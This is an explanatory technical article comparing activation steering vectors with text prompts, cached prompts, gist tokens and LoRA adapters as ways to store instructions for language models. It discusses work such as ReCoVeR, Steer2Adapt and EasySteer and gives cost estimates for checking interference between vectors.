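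### What one entry has to record

The table outlines an entry for "answer in lowercase" in Phi-3 Mini. The layers, positions, strength rule and number of prompt pairs come from the experiments by Stolfo and colleagues.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Phi-3 Mini, instruction-tuned, with the exact release of the weights |
| Vector | 3,072 numbers, scaled to length 1 |
| Layer | 18 if the prompt lacks the instruction, 30 if it contains it |
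| Token positions | Every position in the prompt and the answer |
| Strength rule | Set the activation's component along the vector to the target $z$ |
| Extraction prompts | About 450 pairs, with the markers that open and close each turn |
| Validated range | Kinds of request, languages, answer lengths and system messages tested, with the success rate and number of prompts for each |
| Side effects | Loss of answer quality, share of answers that repeat themselves |
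| Conflicts | "Answer in capitals", and required keywords that contain a capital letter |

The layer field has two values because the layer search gave different results for replacing the written instruction and for reinforcing it. A single layer number is also ambiguous, because some researchers count layers from 0 and others from 1, and "layer 18" can mean the activation that enters the layer or the one that leaves it. If a developer guesses wrong, the vector works less well and no error message appears.

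Some instructions need longer entries. An entry for "be brief" should list how much each steering strength shortens an answer, and an entry that works only across several layers must contain a vector for each layer.

The conflicts field is the hardest to fill in, because whenever a developer adds an instruction, someone has to check it against all the existing ones.

### Storing vectors and checking them

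At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 KB, and 10,000 of them take up about 82 MB. Storing a vector for each of 32 layers would raise this to 2.6 GB, which is still much less than the 16 GB of an 8-billion-parameter model. But 10,000 entries form

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

pairs, and any of them might interfere.

We can estimate the computing time needed to check them from a speed that Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured with EasySteer, the steering software they built. With steering on, a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced about 7,000 tokens a second on one graphics card. The table assumes that speed, answers of 300 tokens, and 50 test prompts per setting.

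| Entries | What the developer checks | Answers | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Each entry alone, at ten layers | 5 million | 2.5 days |
| 10,000 | Every pair, at one setting | 2.5 billion | 3.4 years |
| 83 | Every pair, at one setting | 170,000 | 2 hours |
| 83 | Every triple, at one setting | 4.6 million | 2.3 days |

A library of common output constraints would need 83 entries to cover the 25 types of instruction in IFEval and the 58 in its successor, IFBench. That makes 3,403 pairs, so checking every pair is not a serious obstacle, but it would be for a library of thousands of concepts.

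These are low estimates. Trying five strengths for each vector in a pair would multiply the time by 25, and a larger model would be slower. The estimates also leave out the time needed to judge the answers. A program can check for capital letters, but another model or a person has to decide whether the answer is still good. The developer would have to repeat all of this for each new model.

### What have researchers built?

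The closest thing to a library of instructions is the work of Stolfo and colleagues, whose code Microsoft lists with a date of March 2025. Other developers can use the code and data to repeat the extraction and steering. The developer chooses the instruction by hand, and each vector comes with a layer and a rule for setting its strength. The experiments covered only a few combinations, so developers who wanted to use the vectors together would have to find most of the conflicts themselves.

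Other researchers have gone further in building collections, choosing entries automatically and serving them to users. But their collections mostly contain representations of languages, personality traits and habits of reasoning.

#### Adding a language without changing the others

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of language vectors built to correct language confusion, in which a model answers in the wrong language or switches partway through. Large models do this too. In a 2024 test cited in the paper, users wrote to GPT-4o in another language and asked for Portuguese, and only 88% of the lines it wrote were in Portuguese.

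ReCoVeR needs no prompts with instructions. It uses FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. For each language $l$ and each layer, the researchers average the activations over all sentences and tokens to get $v_l$. Since the content is the same in every language, the average of these vectors over all languages represents the content, and subtracting it leaves the language:

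$$c = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} v_l, \qquad r_l = v_l - c$$

If the question is in the source language $s$ and the answer should be in the target language $t$, they steer towards one and away from the other:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, \frac{r_t - r_s}{\lVert r_t - r_s \rVert}$$

Sterz and colleagues emphasise that a developer can add a language without recomputing the others. An earlier method trained one classifier on all the languages to find the coordinates that distinguish them, so a new language meant retraining it and recomputing every vector. In ReCoVeR, the content vector cancels out of the steering formula:

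$$r_t - r_s = (v_t - c) - (v_s - c) = v_t - v_s$$

Adding a language changes $c$ but not this difference. When the question and the answer are in the same language, ReCoVeR uses $r_t$ alone, so adding a language would shift every entry slightly. With 200 languages already in the average, the shift is only 1/201 of the new language's distance from that average, and the developer could avoid it by keeping $c$ fixed.

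Stolfo and colleagues also computed each instruction vector independently, from its own pairs of prompts. But two of these vectors can still interfere when a developer uses them together.

Sterz and colleagues tested ReCoVeR on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks and 18 languages. They report that it reduced language confusion and largely preserved task accuracy, which the earlier method reduced a lot. When the target language differed from the question's language, the prompt also named the target language, so the vectors were reinforcing a written instruction.

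In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 received a German prompt to name the star closest to Earth and answer in French. Without steering, the model answered "Proxima Centauri" in German. With steering, it answered in French that the closest star is the Sun. The steered answer happens to be better, but the example shows that a language vector can change an answer's content as well as its language.

#### Searching for a mixture

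A developer could also keep a small set of vectors and mix them differently for each task. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two sets of five vectors. The reasoning set consists of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The safety set covers fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. Extracting one vector takes less than five minutes on a single graphics card.

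The vectors stay fixed, and the method looks for five weights $\alpha_i$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i v_i$$

It needs only 12 examples of the new task, divided between questions that the unsteered model gets right and questions that it gets wrong. A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation tries some weights, estimates from the results which others look promising, and tries those next. The score it maximises is

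$$J(\alpha) = \sum_{x \in \text{wrong}} \Delta p(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{x \in \text{right}} \big(\lambda_{\text{flip}}\, I_{\text{flip}}(x) + \lambda_{\text{drop}}\, I_{\text{drop}}(x)\big)$$

The first sum rewards weights that make the correct answer $y$ more probable on examples the model got wrong. The second penalizes each correct answer that becomes wrong ($I_{\text{flip}} = 1$) and, less heavily, each one the model becomes less confident in ($I_{\text{drop}} = 1$). Both penalties are much larger than the possible gains, so the search avoids weights that harm answers that were already correct, which is sensible with only 12 examples.

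Han and colleagues tested nine tasks, including coding, logic and refusing harmful requests, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores rose in all 27 combinations of task and model. They report an average improvement of 8.2%, apparently relative to the original scores. The median gain was 2.7 points. The average was higher, at 4.6 points, because Mistral's refusal score rose far more than any other, from 49.7 to 79.2.

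The mixtures also scored higher than written instructions in 23 of the 27 combinations. But the written instructions were probably poor prompts, since 11 of the 15 reasoning scores were lower with them than without them. A better comparison would let the developer use the same 12 examples to improve the wording.

Steer2Adapt reused the same five vectors across several tasks, and a new task added only five numbers. Its results also show that an entry's name can be a poor guide to when to use it. For coding, the best mixture increased conscientiousness and reduced openness, which makes some intuitive sense. But to reduce bias, the search increased honesty the most and reduced fairness, where a developer choosing entries by name would have increased it. As a side effect, accuracy on tests of English grammar fell by 2.4% on average, and by about 4.5% with the mixtures for sycophancy and refusal.

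Han and colleagues didn't try output constraints. The same search could find weights for a combination such as lowercase, brevity and no commas, using a program to score the answers. The search would take much less computation than training gates for every pair, but it would have to run once for each combination.

#### Choosing an entry for each input

Steer2Adapt finds one mixture per task. Other systems use a router, a small network that makes a new choice for each input. Cai and colleagues describe one such system, RISER, which Ye and colleagues published in 2026. RISER has a library of reasoning vectors, and its router learns how to combine them through a reward for doing the task well.

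*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a router for sparse-autoencoder features that represent reasoning strategies. It has two parts. One encodes the activation at the last token of the reasoning so far, $Y_{<t}$, and the other encodes each feature $f_s$ as a vector of the same size. The match between them is their dot product:

$$\text{score}(Y_{<t}, f_s) = E_c(Y_{<t}) \cdot E_f(f_s)$$

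Training raises this score for a strategy that suits the current state and lowers it for the others. If the encoded state is (2, 1), a strategy encoded as (1, 0) scores 2 and one encoded as (−1, 1) scores −1, so the router would choose the first. Because the strategies have their own encoder, a developer could in principle add a new strategy without changing how the router encodes the state, though this would need to be tested.

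Reasoning strategies need a router because nobody knows in advance when the model should go back and check a step. An instruction like "answer in JSON" usually comes from someone who already knows they want JSON, so a menu or a setting is enough. A router for instructions would be useful mainly for informal requests, such as "just give me the gist", which it would have to match to an entry for brevity. It could also wait to apply an entry until the instruction's condition is met, for instance by adding the vector for a closing question only when the answer is nearly finished.

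#### Running vectors in a service

Researchers often steer a model by attaching their own code to one of its layers. This works for experiments but is too slow for a service with many users. EasySteer, by Xu and colleagues, adds steering to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models efficiently.

EasySteer wraps each layer of the model and changes the layer's output activations. The developer specifies which vectors to apply, at which layers, and under what conditions, such as only at particular tokens or positions, or only while the model writes its answer. If two vectors apply at the same position, the developer can choose to add them or to use only the one with the higher priority. Using only the higher-priority vector partly solves the problem of contradictory entries, such as German and French, provided someone has set the priorities.

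EasySteer comes with precomputed vectors and examples for eight areas: safety, reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness, language, sentiment, personality and style. Format is one item under language, next to programming code and sentence structure, so the library largely covers things other than instructions. For most areas, the study gives one example as evidence. In one of these, a vector for happiness made a model tell someone whose dog had died that losing a pet is "a very special and joyful occasion". The vector worked as labeled, but the reply was inappropriate, so a library entry should record the situations in which someone has tested the vector.

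The measurements of speed are more thorough. Xu and colleagues steered a 1.5-billion-parameter model with vectors of zeros, which leave the answers unchanged, so any slowdown comes from the steering software. The table shows speed as a share of the speed without steering. "Batch" means the model processes many requests at once, and "short" and "long" refer to limits of 128 and 2,048 tokens.

| Steering | Batch, short | Batch, long | One request, short | One request, long |
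|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 90% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| All 28 layers | 88% | 94% | 79% | 84% |
| Three vectors in all layers | 81% | 91% | 66% | 77% |

The overhead is modest for batches, as Xu and colleagues say, but they also call it modest for single requests, where a user could notice a slowdown of a third. Their headline claim that EasySteer is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as other steering software applies to batches of long requests. For single long requests, it was 1.6 to 2 times as fast. Much of the advantage probably comes from vLLM, which the other programs don't use.

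### Other ways to store an instruction

Developers can store an instruction for later use as a vector or in other forms. Most already use the simplest form, a file of sentences. The table compares the options for Llama-3.1-8B. The sizes are calculated at 16 bits per number, and the adapter is a common small type that changes two matrices in every layer.

| | Size | What the developer needs | How to inspect it | How to combine two |
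|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 100 bytes | Any model that accepts a prompt | Read it | Write both |
| Cached text, 10 tokens | 1.3 MB | Own server, or a provider that caches prompts | Read the original text | Cache each combination in each order |
| One gist token | 131 KB | A model trained to use gist tokens | Test it | Put both in the context, then test |
| Adapter | 6.8 MB | The weights, or a service that trains adapters | Test it | Merge them, then test |
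| Vector for one layer | 8 KB | Own server with steering software | Look at the words it promotes, then test | Add them, then test |

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that rates prompting, adapters, steering and other methods on eight criteria, including reliability, data efficiency and how well they combine. It describes prompting as very efficient but sensitive to wording. Its ratings summarise published work and ignore differences in accuracy. The survey also notes that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompts, and seldom with adapters or fine-tuning. So there is little direct evidence on which option stores an instruction best.

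#### Does a vector save computation?

In theory, using a vector takes very little computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, and applying the steering formula at one layer takes about 16,000, a millionth as many. Reading a ten-token instruction takes about 160 billion operations, though only once per request.

The measured times, however, suggest that the written instruction would have been faster than steering. In the tests with long batches, steering one layer increased the average time per answer from 0.2045 to 0.2135 seconds. At the unsteered speed of 7,562 tokens a second, the model could have written 68 more tokens in the extra time, and reading a ten-token instruction takes less time than that. The extra time must come mostly from interrupting the model to change its activations, rather than from the arithmetic. Better software could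 reduce it, and it should matter less in larger models, where each layer takes longer.

Vectors could save more memory if they replaced long instructions. A 2,000-token style guide uses 262 MB of memory while Llama-3.1-8B runs a request. But a vector that can't reproduce a three-word closing sentence probably can't hold the details of a style guide.

#### Caching the instruction

A server can avoid processing the same instruction repeatedly by saving the model's keys and values and loading them for later requests. These are two lists of numbers that every layer computes for each token, and later attention heads use them to find and copy information from that token's position. With them loaded, the model behaves essentially as if it had just processed the text, whereas no vector can guarantee the same behavior.

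This works only if everything before the instruction is also the same, because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. A developer can cache "Answer in lowercase" at the start of the prompt, but not after a query that changes every time. If the developer caches "Answer in lowercase" and "Avoid commas" separately and joins them, the result is inexact because the second instruction's activations were computed without the first. To get exact results for any two of 25 instructions in either order, a developer would have to cache 600 ordered pairs. For instructions this short, it is easier to have the model process the second one again.

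#### Gist tokens

Jesse Mu, Xiang Lisa Li and Noah Goodman introduced gist tokens in 2023 to make such a cache smaller. They put a few special tokens after the instruction and fine-tuned the model while preventing every position after them from attending to the instruction. The answer could depend on the instruction only through the gist tokens, so the model had to learn to compress the instruction into their activations. A developer can then save those activations and use them in place of the instruction's text.

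This resembles the experiment in which Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied activations from the end of an instruction. Gist training requires a model to put the whole instruction into one position. The models in that experiment had never had to do this, and the copies recovered only part of the instruction's effect.

Gist tokens should handle instructions like an exact closing sentence better than instruction vectors do, for two reasons. They can carry the particular words of one instruction because they aren't averaged over different versions. Attention heads can also attend to them when needed, whereas steering with an instruction vector adds the same vector at every token. Once trained, the model can compress a new instruction just by reading it, while the steering tokens of Radevski and colleagues need training for each instruction. But the developer has to change the model's weights and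 check that nothing else got worse.

#### Adapters

The most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's existing matrices:

$$Wx + BAx$$

Like a vector, $BAx$ is added to the activation, but it depends on the input $x$. An adapter can therefore push differently at the start of an answer and at the end, or for a list and a story. This flexibility requires training on examples and more storage. According to calculations in Stanford NLP's *On representation steering*, an adapter for one matrix stores $2r$ times as many numbers as a vector, where $r$ is the number of rows in $A$. With $r = 8$, that is 16 times as many. The calculated extra computation is only about 0.003% for an adapter at one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, but EasySteer's measurements suggest the slowdown may be larger in practice.

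Adapters may also combine better than vectors. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from this premise and propose a way to turn adapters into vectors. The idea is easiest to see with a single matrix. Let $\Delta W = BA$ be the adapter's change and $s$ its strength. The output is

$$(W + s\,\Delta W)\,x = Wx + s\,\Delta W x$$

so increasing $s$ moves the activation in the direction $\Delta W x$. Averaging over many inputs gives the steering vector

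$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Delta W x_m = \Delta W \bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. The vector does what the adapter would do to an average input and drops everything the adapter does differently from one input to another. In a full model, later layers respond non-linearly, so Kunda and colleagues compute the slope at $s = 0$ and treat it as an approximation that gets less accurate as the strength grows. They also train a correction for combined adapters and adjust its size so that the slope varies less between inputs and strengths.

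They report that the resulting vectors control single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. If other researchers confirm this, a developer could store adapters and derive small vectors from them when needed. But each instruction would then require training, which takes more work than computing a mean difference. Merged adapters aren't a reliable basis for a library either, since they mostly failed on new combinations of three instructions in tests by Radevski and colleagues.

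### When does a vector have an advantage?

A vector is most clearly useful for an instruction that applies evenly to the whole answer and that the model often fails to follow when it is written in the prompt. Examples are instructions to write in lowercase or in a particular language. The developer can keep the written instruction and add the vector, so a weak vector does little harm to compliance.

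A vector also suits instructions that are a matter of degree, such as "be brief", because the developer can adjust the vector's strength instead of rewording the instruction.

Vectors may also make it easier to control when an instruction applies. Software can switch a vector on after the 300th token and off after the 400th without adding anything to the text that the model reads. Ostermann and colleagues include this kind of reversibility among their eight criteria. To do the same with words, the developer would have to interrupt the answer and insert a new instruction, which would then stay in the context. Most experiments with constraints haven't used this control over timing and apply a vector from beginning to end.

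Some behaviours are also easier to show than to describe. A company might have a thousand emails in the tone it wants and no good description of that tone. A developer could derive a vector from the emails, as researchers have done with traits. The main alternative would be to train an adapter on the same emails. The adapter would probably do better if there were enough emails, but a vector needs fewer examples.

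All of these uses require access to the model's activations. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own server have that access, but people who use a commercial model through its public interface can usually send only text, so they can't use a vector unless the provider offers steering as a service.
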